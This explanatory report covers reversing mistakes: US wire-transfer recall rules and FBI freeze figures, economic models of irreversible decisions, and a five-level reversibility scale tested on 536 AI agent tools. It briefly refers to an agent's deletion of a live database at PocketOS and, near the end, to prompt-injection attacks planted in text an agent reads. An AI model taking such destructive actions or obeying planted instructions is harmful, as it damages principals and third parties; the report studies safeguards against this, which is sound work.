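In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted, sets the rules for wire transfers between businesses. A sender can cancel a payment order without the receiving bank's consent only if the cancellation reaches the bank in time for it to act before accepting the order. After that, the bank must agree, unless the payment system's rules allow cancellation without its agreement. Once the recipient's own bank has accepted the order, the order must also have been unauthorised or the result of certain mistakes, such as a duplicate payment, an overpayment, or a payment to someone with no right to it.

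The sender can therefore have very little time to cancel a payment without consent, and afterwards the recipient's bank has little to gain by helping. Its customer may insist that the payment was genuine, and may sue if the bank takes the money out of the account. For this reason, the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* tells fraud victims to request a "hold harmless" or indemnity letter along with the recall, which promises to cover the bank's losses from returning the money. Article 4A similarly requires a sender who asks for a late cancellation to cover the bank's losses, whether or not the cancellation works.

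Banks can also freeze an account, which keeps the money in place while people argue about who owns it. In 2018 the FBI set up a Recovery Asset Team to request such freezes for victims of fraud. If a victim's complaint meets its criteria, the team sends the details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks the bank to freeze the account. For transfers abroad, the team works through the US Treasury's financial crime unit and the FBI's overseas offices.

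The latest results are in the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The domestic loss in the table comes from the FBI page on domestic freezes, and the international loss is calculated by subtracting the domestic loss from the total.

| Transfers in 2025 | Incidents | Reported loss | Frozen | Share of money frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
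| International | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| All | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |
| All, victims aged 60 or over | 642 | $65 million | $33 million | 50% |

The FBI's 58% "success rate" is a share of money, not of cases, so one large transfer that a bank freezes in time can outweigh dozens of small ones that it doesn't. The page on domestic freezes calls its 61% a "recovery rate", but that figure also counts frozen money, which may not have been returned. Neither document reports how much victims eventually received.

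### How much delay matters

The FBI tells victims that "time is of the essence", but it doesn't publish success rates by how soon after the transfer victims reported it, so these figures don't show how much a victim's chances fall with each hour of delay.

One of its cases does show why they fall. In March 2025 a home buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The account's owner, also a scam victim, had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. Once the money moves, freezing the first account no longer helps, and the FBI has to send a new request to another bank, possibly in another country.

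In August 2025 other home buyers sent more than $449,000 to a criminal posing as their lawyers. They told their own bank, and their real lawyers tried but failed to reach the receiving bank. When the FBI's team contacted the receiving bank, it replied that the full amount was still in the account and on hold. The bank may have placed the hold before the FBI asked, perhaps after the buyers' report, but it evidently had the power to keep the money safe.

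Delay mattered less to Citibank. After a week, the bank could still pursue its money because the recipients were professional investment managers whose names and addresses it knew. Delay probably matters most when the recipient is a thief, and least when the recipient is known, solvent and willing to defend its position in court.

### Why 58% is not the chance of recovering a mistaken payment

The 58% covers only cases that the FBI's team took up, so it leaves out victims who noticed too late or never reported the fraud. The Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. The team acted in 3,900 incidents, about one for every 260 complaints, and the money it froze equaled about 3% of those losses. The 3% isn't the right estimate for bank transfers either, because more than half of the losses were in complaints involving cryptocurrency,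 where there may be no bank to ask for a freeze.

The figures also cover fraud, not ordinary mistakes. Mistakes may be easier to reverse, because a thief tries to move the money before anyone can stop it, while someone who receives a stranger's payment by accident may leave it untouched and return it when asked. But the FBI's team helps victims of fraud, and a company whose agent typed the wrong account number can't expect the same help.

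There is much less data on mistaken payments. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) reports five mistaken wire transfers of hundreds of millions of dollars each that had become public since 2014, which its author found while researching a brief for the Citibank appeal. Banks have no reason to announce a mistaken payment that the recipient returns the same afternoon, so public cases probably overstate how often recipients refuse. In the Citibank case, lenders voluntarily returned about 43% of the principal, but this is a single case in which the recipients had an unusually large amount to gain by refusing.

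### Able, willing and compellable

"Third-party cooperation" covers three separate conditions. A party is *able* to reverse an action if it still controls what the reversal requires, such as the money or a copy of the data. It is *willing* if it will reverse the action when asked. It is *compellable* if a court, a regulator or a contract can force it to.

| Party | Able? | Willing? | Compellable? |
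|---|---|---|---|
| Managers who returned Citibank's money | Yes | Yes | Citibank never had to find out |
| Managers who refused | Yes, and a court order kept the money in place | No | No, according to the trial court in 2021; yes, according to the appeals court in 2022 |
| A bank holding stolen money | Until the money leaves the account | Depends on its policy and on who asks | Often, with a court order |
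| A thief who has spent the money | No | No | In law, but it recovers little |

These conditions change at different speeds. The recipient can lose the ability to return the money within hours if it moves the funds. Its willingness depends on what it stands to gain and on its relations with the sender, and a promise to cover its losses may make it more willing. Compulsion is slow and expensive, and it works only if the recipient can still comply when the court rules. A freeze is valuable because it preserves the ability to return the money until it is clear whether the recipient is willing or can be compelled. Anyone who wants to use a single probability of cooperation in a formula should first estimate each condition separately, along with its time and cost.

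Before letting an agent make payments, a principal can check whether the payee is a known business or a new account, whether it is already owed money, and whether the debt is due. A regular supplier is easy to find and will probably want to keep a good customer, but it may have a legal right to keep a mistaken payment. A stranger usually has no such right, but may have emptied the account before anyone asks for the money back.

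## What economics says about decisions that are costly to reverse

Citibank could have caught its error by holding the wires overnight. Economists have studied this tradeoff between acting sooner and knowing more since the 1970s, mostly in decisions about wilderness, factories and climate policy. Their models can help calculate how large a loss from having to reverse an action is worth risking to act immediately.

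### Giving up the chance to decide later

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a piece of wilderness that its owner could develop now or later. Nobody yet knows how much people will value the wilderness in future, but they will find out later. An owner who waits can still build if the wilderness turns out to be worth little, but one who builds now can't restore it if it turns out to be precious. Building now therefore gives up the chance to decide with the later information, and an ordinary comparison of expected benefits leaves out that loss. The loss matters even to an owner who cares only about the average outcome, not about risk.

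Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year and called it the *irreversibility effect*, in which a rational person who expects more information before a future choice will take a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger tested this in a laboratory by giving people a portfolio decision followed by an investment decision (*Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, 1996). Their data strongly supported Henry's prediction.

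Economists call the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment *quasi-option value*. According to OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis, it arises only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more by waiting.

### A machine that the firm can resell

In Arrow and Fisher's example, building on wilderness destroys it permanently, but a firm that regrets buying a machine can usually recover some money by selling it. Abel and Eberly's *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* (1996) studies firms that buy capital at one price and can sell it only at a lower one. The gap between the two prices measures how irreversible the purchase is, from fully reversible when the prices are equal to completely irreversible when the resale price is zero.

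Suppose a machine costs €100,000 and earns €10,000 in the first period. It then proves to be worth either €150,000 or €60,000, with equal chance, and its owner can resell it at that point for r. A firm that waits misses the first €10,000 but can still buy the machine for €100,000 once its worth is known. Money counts the same in both periods.

A firm that buys now will keep a good machine. If the machine is bad, the firm will keep it or sell it, whichever brings in more. On average, buying now yields

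0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × max(60, r) − 100 + 10.

A firm that waits buys the machine only if it is good, so waiting yields

0.5 × (150 − 100) = 25.

If the resale price is 60 or less, buying now yields 15, which is 10 less than waiting, though a simple appraisal based only on profit would approve the purchase. Buying now and waiting yield the same at a resale price of 80, and with a full refund, buying now yields 35. The firm should therefore buy now only if the resale price exceeds 80, so that its reversal loss (the part of the price it doesn't get back) is less than 20.

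There is a simpler way to make the comparison. Waiting costs the firm 10 in early earnings, and it saves the reversal loss in the half of cases where the machine is bad. Buying now is better if

value of acting early > chance of a mistake × reversal loss,

which in this case is 10 > 0.5 × (100 − r). Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule for investments that nobody can reverse: invest only when deferring the project costs more than the information from waiting is expected to be worth. The figure of 150 has dropped out of the comparison, because a firm that waits also ends up with the machine if it is good. If a good machine were worth 500, both choices would be more profitable, but the acceptable reversal loss would still be 20.

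For an agent's mistake, the counterpart of the reversal loss is the sum of the reversal cost, the interim harm and any residue, to the extent that anyone can price them.

Economists use "option value" for two different quantities, which can differ a lot. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait from the net value of waiting. Suppose nobody will buy the machine second-hand. A firm that waits can expect to make 25 if it learns and 5 if it doesn't, so the information is worth 25 − 5 = 20. But by waiting, the firm gives up the 15 it could expect to make by buying now, so waiting is worth only 25 − 15 = 10. Someone who counts the first figure as the benefit of asking for approval will ask too often.

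### Options gained and lost

Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1995), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, a working paper published the next year, describe such a purchase as an exchange of options. By buying now, the firm gains a *put option*, the right to sell the machine later at a known price. It also uses up a *call option*, the right to buy the machine later. The effective price of buying now is

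purchase price − value of the put option + value of the call option.

The call option on the machine is worth 0.5 × (150 − 100) = 25. At a resale price of 80, the put option is worth 0.5 × (80 − 60) = 10. The effective price is therefore 100 + 25 − 10 = 115, which equals what the firm expects the machine to bring in, 10 at first and 105 on average afterwards. If the firm can't resell the machine, the effective price is 125, so buying it at once makes sense only if the firm expects it to bring in at least 1.25 times its purchase price.

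Irreversibility alone is therefore no reason to wait. If this is the firm's only chance to buy, it has no call option to lose. Buying yields 15 rather than nothing, even if the firm can never resell the machine.

Greater uncertainty isn't always a reason to wait either, because it can make both buying now and waiting more valuable. Suppose the machine will prove to be worth 170 or 40 instead of 150 or 60, which leaves the average unchanged. If the firm can't resell the machine, the advantage of waiting doubles from 10 to 20. But if the firm can resell it for 90, buying now is better by 5 in both cases, because the firm will sell a bad machine whether it is worth 60 or 40. The resale price limits the firm's loss. The ability to undo an agent's action limits its principal's loss in a similar way, but only if someone notices the mistake before the undo window closes.

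The floor may also be lowest when the firm needs it. Abel and colleagues give the example of a steel company that wants to sell a plant because the steel market is depressed, when nobody else will pay much for one. The company's office furniture holds its value better because firms in other industries can use it. Citibank had a similar problem. Revlon's apparent insolvency gave lenders a reason to keep the money, and it also made Revlon unlikely to repay the bank. An estimate of reversal cost based on ordinary conditions may therefore be too low for the conditions in which a reversal is needed.

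In the machine example, a gap of 10 or 15 between the two prices makes no difference to the decision. *Uncertainty and the Cost of Reversal* (2005) similarly finds that when people can reverse a position at an affordable cost, better information alone isn't enough to favour flexibility. But the quantitative analysis in the working-paper version of *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* suggests that even a small gap brings the costs that govern buying and selling closer to their levels under complete irreversibility than under free reversal. The difference is probably due to timing. The machine's buyer can wait only once and loses a whole period's earnings by doing so, whereas Abel and Eberly's firm adjusts its capital repeatedly and can briefly delay each purchase at little cost. The 20% gap that is acceptable in the example shouldn't be used as a general tolerance.

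At the other extreme, where the gap is zero, Davis and Cairns (2015) show in *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* that uncertainty doesn't affect timing. The firm only has to compare what the machine earns now with what it costs to hold now, as if it were renting the machine.

Economists still use the price gap as their measure of irreversibility. *The Macroeconomics of Irreversibility* (Baley and Blanco, 2024) uses data on individual firms' investments to infer the size of the gap. The firms' past behaviour contains evidence of what a reversal would cost, so nobody has to ask them. A company with records of its AI agents' mistakes could try something similar.

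### How the threshold moves

The largest acceptable reversal loss depends on what the firm gains by acting early and what it would learn by waiting. In the table, L is the reversal loss, 100 − r. It can't exceed 40, because the firm would keep a bad machine worth 60 rather than sell it for less.

| Assumption | Buying now yields | Waiting yields | Largest acceptable L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 35 − 0.5L | 25 | 20 |
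| The machine earns 5 in the first period | 30 − 0.5L | 25 | 10 |
| The machine earns 15 in the first period | 40 − 0.5L | 25 | 30 |
| The chance of a bad machine is 80% | 20 − 0.8L | 10 | 12.5 |
| Waiting brings an inspector's opinion that is right 80% of the time | 35 − 0.5L | 20 − 0.1L | 37.5 |
| Waiting reveals nothing | 35 − 0.5L | 25 − 0.5L | Any |

The inspector in the table wrongly rejects a fifth of good machines and wrongly passes a fifth of bad ones, which the firm then buys and has to resell. Waiting for the inspector's opinion prevents fewer mistakes than waiting for the truth, and it makes the firm miss some good machines. The acceptable reversal loss therefore nearly doubles, from 20 to 37.5. In the last row, the firm that waits still buys blind, a period later, so waiting only loses it the early earnings.

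Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the irreversibility effect can disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces new information. If the firm can learn the machine's worth only by using it, the last row of the table applies however long the firm waits.

An agent that asks a person before acting is also waiting, which delays the task, and answering takes the person's time. In the investment models, investors learn more just by waiting, but an approver's answer is informative only if the approver knows or checks something that the agent doesn't. Citibank's three approvals added no information because everyone shared the same mistaken belief. Any rule for when an agent should ask first therefore depends on how often approvers catch mistakes as well as on what a mistake costs to reverse.

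Regulators face a similar choice between approving a project beforehand and stopping it afterwards. A Bocconi University summary of research on the timing of regulation gives the example of drilling for oil in a sensitive area. Allowing the drilling but keeping the option to stop it later adds flexibility, if reversal isn't too expensive. But businesses that fear a costly reversal may not start projects that would have benefited society. The same could happen with agents if one person benefits from an action and another can later order its reversal.

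### Revocability and reversibility

In the machine example, reversing a purchase means getting money back, and any money will do. *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) covers cases where people must first decide what would count as getting something back. Verbruggen argues that the decision literature defines reversibility poorly, and he separates two ideas.

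*Revocability* is a property of an action and can be measured by the cost of revoking it, which changes over time. *Reversibility* is "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". It depends on revoking costs, how long the impacts last, and whether anything can substitute for what was lost. Verbruggen treats reversibility as a matter of degree, ranging from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end.

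The design firm's misdirected email was easy to revoke only for the first thirty seconds, so any estimate of how hard an action is to revoke should say when it applies. The PocketOS case shows that revoking an action doesn't always undo its effects. The deletion was reversed quickly once Railway acted, but the rental firms' Saturday had already been disrupted.

In Verbruggen's account, how substitutable something is depends on how much weight people give to strict identity and how much to function. A broadcaster that needs a season of television to show can use a second edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, but an editor who cared about the first cut would say that it was lost. People have to decide what counts as a good enough substitute before they can state a revoking cost, so a cost in euros already contains that judgement. The distinction between restoration and compensation raises the same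 issue, and Verbruggen makes the judgement an explicit input.

*Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* seems to have drawn no published rejoinder. The IDEAS index of economics papers lists ten works that cite it, none of them a formal comment, though such lists are often incomplete. Later authors have mostly developed the ideas in their own fields. Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, sets two conditions for a reversible technology: society can stop its further development and use, and can undo its unwanted outcomes. Switching off an AI agent meets only the first condition, because it does not reverse the payments the agent has already made.

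Verbruggen's complaint about poor definitions still holds in environmental science. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) covers 91 articles that made substantive use of the terms, about three quarters of which gave no definition. Some authors used "irreversible" in a relative sense, for changes that nobody can reverse within a period that matters to people, while others used it categorically, for events such as extinction. An "irreversible" label on an agent's tool could have either meaning, but only the relative one needs a time limit.

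### Where the arithmetic breaks down

A resale price reflects only the seller's loss. Suppose reversing the machine's purchase costs the firm 15 and its neighbours another 15. The firm compares its own 15 with its limit of 20 and buys, though the total loss of 30 is over the limit. PocketOS's customers were in the same position as the neighbours. Counting everyone's losses would, in principle, solve this problem.

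Other losses have no price that people would accept as adequate. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, calls losses irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier situation or when the available remedies aren't enough, and adds that outsiders may never know whether they are enough. For such cases he describes a precautionary principle under which people pay a premium to keep things as they are while they gather information. Verbruggen considers cost-benefit analysis useful for simpler decisions but thinks it works poorly for highly complex ones, where the trade-offs aren't about money. For an agent that handles medical records or private letters, a single sum for the reversal loss would probably hide its most important part.

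The calculation also needs a probability, and often no one has a good estimate of it. *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* replaces probabilities with a rule for comparing choices by their worst outcomes. Its results resemble the standard ones, but with important differences in size. In the machine example, the worst outcome is 10 − L from buying now and nothing from waiting, so the largest acceptable reversal loss falls from 20 to 10.

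A firm with a rough idea of the odds can be less cautious. It can divide the value of acting early by the reversal loss to find the chance of a bad machine at which the two choices are equally good. If acting early is worth 10 and the reversal loss is 40, that chance is 25%. The firm then only has to judge whether the true chance is above or below 25%, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

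Waiting can be irreversible too. *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* (Ha-Duong, 1998) points out that climate policy has to balance two kinds of irreversibility. Societies that delay may have to cut emissions much faster later, while societies that act early may sink money into investments that prove over-cautious. *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Saphores and Carr) finds that because of this tension there is no simple irreversibility effect when uncertainty is small. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, suggests asking how far a similar action taken later could still achieve similar benefits with similarly low harms.

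Whether the firm should buy the machine now or wait depends on the machine's future price. If the price will rise to 110, waiting yields 20 instead of 25, and the most the firm can accept losing on resale rises from 20 to 30. If the price will rise above 120, the firm should buy now even if it can never resell the machine.

Some agents face this problem regularly. Suppose that at 2 a.m. a security agent sees signs that someone is using a stolen password. If it locks the account and is wrong, an employee can't work until the help desk opens. If it asks first and nobody answers until 9 a.m., the thief has had seven hours to copy files, and locking the account then won't undo the copying.

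## A five-level scale tested on 536 agent tools

Comparing the value of acting early with the loss from a reversal requires an estimate for each action. An agent may have hundreds of tools and call several a minute, so nobody can make that estimate every time. A deployer can instead assign each tool to an action tier beforehand. In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi published a scale for this called Reversibility Classes, along with a registry that places 536 real tools on it. Their classifier program takes a proposed tool call and returns its level before the call runs.

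### The five levels

| Level | What recovery takes | Default rule | Example from the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because no outside state changes | Act alone | Listing the changes that a programmer is about to save |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the principal can write it back, and no outsider has observed the change | Act, then notify | Saving a new version of a code project |
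| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an equivalent state that the principal accepts, at a limited and knowable cost | Ask, or spend from a budget approved in advance | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort; also covers any change to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Ask every time | Closing a browser tab |
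| R4, irreversible | Nothing works, as with disclosure or unrecoverable destruction | Never act alone | Running a database command that changes data |

A person may still authorise an action at R4. The rule only stops the agent from taking it on its own.

An action is at R1 if it meets all three conditions for restoration. If it doesn't, its level depends largely on which condition fails. Without a full record, the principal can at best get an acceptable substitute, which is R2. If someone else has to write the state back, the action is at R3. If the action discloses something to an outsider, it is at R4.

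Many actions are at R3 rather than R2 because undoing them requires a third party's cooperation. Suppose an agent orders the wrong chairs. If the shop's terms let any buyer cancel online for a 10% fee, the order is at R2, since the principal knows the cost and needs nobody's permission. If the shop decides on each return individually, the same order is at R3.

R3 covers a wide range of cases. Citibank's mistaken payment would probably have been at R3 both for the lenders who returned the money when asked and for those who kept it for two years. The PocketOS deletion would have been at R3 or R4, depending on whether the person choosing the level knew that Railway kept a copy. With Railway's 48-hour delay in place, Crane could have reversed the deletion himself, which suggests R1, but deleting a live database takes it offline, and R3 includes every change to availability. Waghmare and Sufi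 acknowledge that R3 combines the need for a person's help with a blanket rule about access and availability.

The scale hardly accounts for time. A registry record can include an undo window, but this field is optional, and there is no level for an action that is easy to undo today but impossible to undo next week. The classifier also picks a level before the call runs, so it can't account for how long someone will take to notice a mistake. R1 can include both an edit that a colleague checks within the hour and one that nobody reads for a year. The scale represents cost only slightly better, since a "limited and knowable" cost could be €5 or €50,000. The numerical scores proposed by other researchers might capture that difference.

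### How the classifier picks a level

One tool can have effects at different levels. A database tool that accepts any command can read a single row or delete a whole table. The registry therefore gives each tool the level of its most serious effect, and separate rules lower the level for particular inputs. Waghmare and Sufi advise that such a rule should match a narrow form of input known to be safe, rather than check that dangerous words are absent. Database commands that read data usually begin with SELECT, for example, but a SELECT command can call a function that changes data, so a rule can't rely on the first word alone. The classifier assigns R4 to any tool it doesn't recognise, unless a trusted source has described what the tool does.

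A deployer can also lower a tool's level by arranging to save the earlier state before each call, though this doesn't lower the level of a disclosure. The deployer has to specify what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. The classifier applies the lower level only after the save is confirmed, and if the save fails, the tool returns to its original level. The classifier doesn't make the backup or check that it is complete.

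Waghmare and Sufi checked 738 combinations of rules and inputs, and the classifier returned the expected level every time. They derived the expected levels from the same rules, so the checks show that the classifier follows its rules but don't test whether the rules are right.

### The hints that tools already carry

All of the registry's tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A *server* is a program that offers tools, such as one for reading and changing a calendar. A *host* is the application in which a person uses the agent, such as a coding assistant. The host runs the model and forwards its tool calls to the server. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the standard's developer kits.

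A server's author can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool, which Model Context Protocol (2025) defines as follows:

- *Read-only*: the tool doesn't change its environment.
- *Destructive*: its changes may destroy something, rather than only add to what is there.
- *Idempotent*: repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect.
- *Open-world*: it may deal with outside entities, as a web search does.

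If a tool's author leaves out the hints, the standard defaults to the worst case, in which the tool changes things, may destroy them, has a new effect each time it is called and interacts with outside systems. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random and got 195 to start. Of the 2,766 tools those 195 offered, 58.8% had no hints.

A host can use the hints to decide when to ask for approval, but few do. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced the source code of 41 open-source hosts and developer kits. In 39 of them, a hint that a tool was destructive changed nothing under the default settings. Hints can also be false. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) point out in a blog post that a server can describe a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway.

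Waghmare and Sufi mapped the hints to their own levels to see how much information the hints contain. Read-only tools get R0, and all other open-world tools get R4. The remaining tools, which stay inside a closed environment, get R3 if they might destroy something and R1 otherwise. No combination of hints gives R2, because no hint covers compensation. Tools without hints get R4, so a host that relied only on this mapping would treat more than half of Afsar's tools as irreversible, including any that only look something up.

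Comparable hints were available for 481 of the 536 tools. The level translated from the hints differed from the registry's label for 118 of these (24.5%). It was stricter for 85 tools and more lenient for 33. The difference changed whether the host would ask for approval for 61 tools, of which 41 needed approval only under the hints and 20 only under the registry's labels. Ten tools that the registry puts at R4 had hints that translated to R0. These figures can't establish how often the hints are wrong, because the registry's labels are drafts.

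### Most agreement is at the ends of the scale

Waghmare and Sufi drafted and audited the registry with AI assistance. To check the labels, Sufi then reviewed 150 tools, made up of every tool at R1 and R2 and a selection from the other levels. The table shows where the hints and Sufi's ratings matched the registry.

| Registry label | Tools | Share of registry | Hints match | Sufi's rating matches |
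|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 62.1% | 280 of 303 | 28 of 34 |
| R1 | 31 | 5.8% | 7 of 28 | 1 of 31 |
| R2 | 18 | 3.4% | 0 of 13 | 5 of 16 |
| R3 | 39 | 7.3% | 3 of 39 | 11 of 33 |
| R4 | 115 | 21.5% | 73 of 98 | 30 of 34 |
| All | 536 | 100% | 363 of 481 | 75 of 148 |

Most of the tools do nothing that anyone would need to undo. Only 88 of them, about 16%, are at R1, R2 or R3. (These are shares of the tools on offer. How often deployed agents do something irreversible depends on which tools they call.)

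Sufi's ratings matched the registry for 75 of 148 tools, or 51%. Sufi left two payment tools unrated because there was too little evidence of how they worked. The 51% isn't an accuracy rate, because nobody has established the right level for each tool. It doesn't measure independent agreement either, because Sufi co-authored the scale and, for 139 of the tools, approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. Waghmare and Sufi rightly don't report Cohen's kappa, a statistic that measures how far two independent raters agree beyond chance. They acknowledge that this review doesn't replace the three-rater experiment they had proposed.

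The 51% also isn't an estimate for the whole registry, because the review included every tool from the two smallest levels. If the match rate at each level held for all of that level's tools, about 74% of the registry would match.

Sufi's ratings matched the labels for 58 of 68 tools at R0 and R4, but for only 17 of 80 at the three levels between them. The hints matched for 10 of the 80 comparable tools at those middle levels. A yes-or-no test would already separate most of the tools at the two ends, so agreement is weakest at the levels where the five-level scale adds information.

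Sufi rated 67 tools higher than their labels and six lower. Of the 31 tools labelled R1, the level at which an agent may act first and notify afterwards, Sufi kept one there and moved the other 30 to levels that require approval. If those ratings are right, almost no tool in the registry qualifies for the R1 rule without special arrangements.

Waghmare and Sufi trace the differences to assumptions about who might observe a change, who can carry out the recovery, and whether to count a possible failure. For example, moving a meeting may send an automatic email to the invitees. The scale doesn't count such incidental notices and classifies the action by whether someone can move the meeting back, but a reviewer who counts the email would choose a higher level. Some of the AI's suggestions were plain errors, such as proposing R0 for a browser search tool because it overlooked an option that writes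 the results to a file.

Clearer instructions would settle some of these disagreements, but others depend on facts about a particular deployment that aren't in the tool's description. Waghmare and Sufi tested several such cases by carrying out actions and then trying to undo them.

### Undoing an edit after a colleague has changed the file

In one experiment, an agent edited a private text file, and in some cases another person then edited a different paragraph or the same line. The researchers tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The first restored the saved copy regardless of any later edit, and the second restored it only if the file hadn't changed since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to remove only the agent's changes. Each combination of later edit and undo method gave the same result on all four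 versions of the file tested, which differed in character set and line endings.

| After the agent's edit | Put back the saved copy | Put it back only if nothing has changed | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Later edit to another paragraph | Later work lost | No undo; both edits stay | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
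| Later edit to the same line | Later work lost | No undo; both edits stay | No undo; both edits stay |

Putting back the saved copy met the strict definition of restoration every time, but it also destroyed any later work on the file. Returning to the starting state and preserving later work are therefore different goals. Let *s* be the file at the start, *a* the agent's edit and *b* the colleague's later edit, so the file is now *b*(*a*(*s*)). Putting back the saved copy produces *s*, but the principal wants *b*(*s*), which has only the colleague's edit. The two are the same only if *b* changes nothing.

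Sometimes *b*(*s*) doesn't exist. If the colleague corrected a sentence that the agent had added, there is nothing in the original file to correct. In the experiment, the merge stopped when both edits were on the same line. Stopping leaves the agent's mistake in place until a person decides what to do, but it doesn't destroy anything.

*EvoUndo* (2026) uses the same distinction for agents that modify the software around their own model. In its 300 test tasks, the agent makes one change and then a second, legitimate one, and the recovery must undo only the first. A full rollback fails this test even when it restores the old state exactly. More selective methods did worse when both changes affected the same part of the system.

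Work done after a mistake builds up until the mistake is undone, as it did over the weekend at PocketOS. A company that tests its undo procedure immediately after a trial action won't discover this problem, because nobody has had time to do any work since.

Waghmare and Sufi made the edits one after another. They didn't test what happens if a colleague saves a change in the instant between the check and the restoration, as someone could in a busy shared system.

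### A saved version, a table and a row

The researchers also ran six real tools for Git and SQLite, a small database program. They tried 16 situations with two texts each, and repeating the whole test gave identical results. They chose the situations to test particular claims about recovery, so the results don't indicate how often an undo fails in practice.

In Git, a commit saves a new version of a project. The registry rates the commit tool R1 because a command called a soft reset can undo a commit. In the ordinary case, the reset restored everything the researchers measured. It failed when the agent committed during a merge, which combines two lines of work. During a merge, Git keeps marker files that record the other line. The soft reset restored the project's files and the list of changes ready to save, but not the markers. Everything looks normal to the programmer, but the next commit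 will have no link to the other line, so Git will treat the two lines as if they had never been combined.

Another failure occurred when a contributor committed after the agent. Telling Git to go back one commit then removed the contributor's commit from the top of the project's history and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file was still on disk, so the work wasn't lost. A simple check that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented the failure.

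The SQLite tests show why creating a table is rated R2 instead of R1. Deleting the new table usually returned the database to its earlier state. But if the table numbers its rows automatically, SQLite creates an internal table to keep count, and that internal table remained, empty, after the deletion. Few people would care about this, but a more serious problem arose when someone had added a row to the new table before the agent's action was undone. Deleting the table returned the database to its exact original state but also erased that person's row.

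The tool that changes existing data is at R4, the most restrictive level. SQLite makes each change permanent before the tool reports back, so its usual undo command, ROLLBACK, comes too late. The researchers could still reverse a change if they had saved the old value. Suppose the agent changes a price from €10 to €12. The reversing command sets the price to €10 *only where it is still €12*. This restored the value and left later edits to other rows alone. If someone had since changed the same price to €15, the command would do nothing. Saving one number beforehand thus made an R4 action easy to undo, provided that no outsider had acted on the wrong price in the meantime.

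### Closed tabs in three browsers

Closing a browser tab can destroy whatever the user was typing. The researchers typed drafts into test pages that stored text in different ways, using Chromium, Firefox and Safari. They then closed the tab and tried either to restore it or to open the same page again. Each result was the same for two drafts and when the test was repeated.

| How the page stored the draft | Tab restored in Chromium or Firefox | Tab restored in Safari | Page opened afresh in any of the three |
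|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, not stored | Full draft | Empty | Empty |
| Plain text box, in storage for that tab | Full draft | Empty | Empty |
| Plain text box, stored on the computer at every change | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| Plain text box, stored on the computer at the first change only | Full draft | First change only | First change only |
| Rich-text editor, not stored | Empty | Empty | Empty |

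Restoring the tab never recovered the rich-text draft, and in Safari it recovered only what the page had stored on the computer. Restarting Chromium or Firefox with the same user profile also recovered only text stored on the computer, and restarting with a fresh profile recovered nothing.

Safari's results may have differed because of the test setup rather than the browser. The researchers operated Safari through its ordinary desktop windows but controlled the other two browsers with automation software, and the profiles also differed. An empty text box shows only that these ways of recovering the draft didn't work, not that it was gone for good.

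The registry rates closing a tab R3, and Sufi rated one version of the action R4. Neither label fits every row of the table. Closing a tab is nearly harmless if the page stores every change, but none of the tested methods recovered any of an unsaved rich-text draft. An agent's deployer could choose a better level by taking a few minutes to check how the particular page stores text. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that registry records could include more of this context, but they haven't tested a revised scale.

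### No reduction in approvals

In runs without an attack, Waghmare and Sufi's graded scale would have led to about as many approval requests as a simpler rule, although a graded scale should let an agent do more on its own. They counted the calls at which their software would have asked for approval in 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under a rule based on whether a call reads or writes.

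The way the software used the scale helps explain the slight increase. It asked for approval at R2, R3 and R4, with no pre-approved budget for R2, and otherwise left the host's own settings in force, so the five levels worked as two. Saving earlier states would have removed only one of the 1,904 requests, because few of the recorded actions were private file edits that a saved copy could restore.

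The software did better against attacks in which someone plants instructions in text that the agent reads. In 29 runs, the researchers could identify the action that carried out a successful attack. Their software would have asked before all 29 of these actions, and the simpler rule before 18. The software would have asked before the other 11 because it treats retrieving a web page as a possible way to leak data, which has little to do with whether anyone could undo the action.

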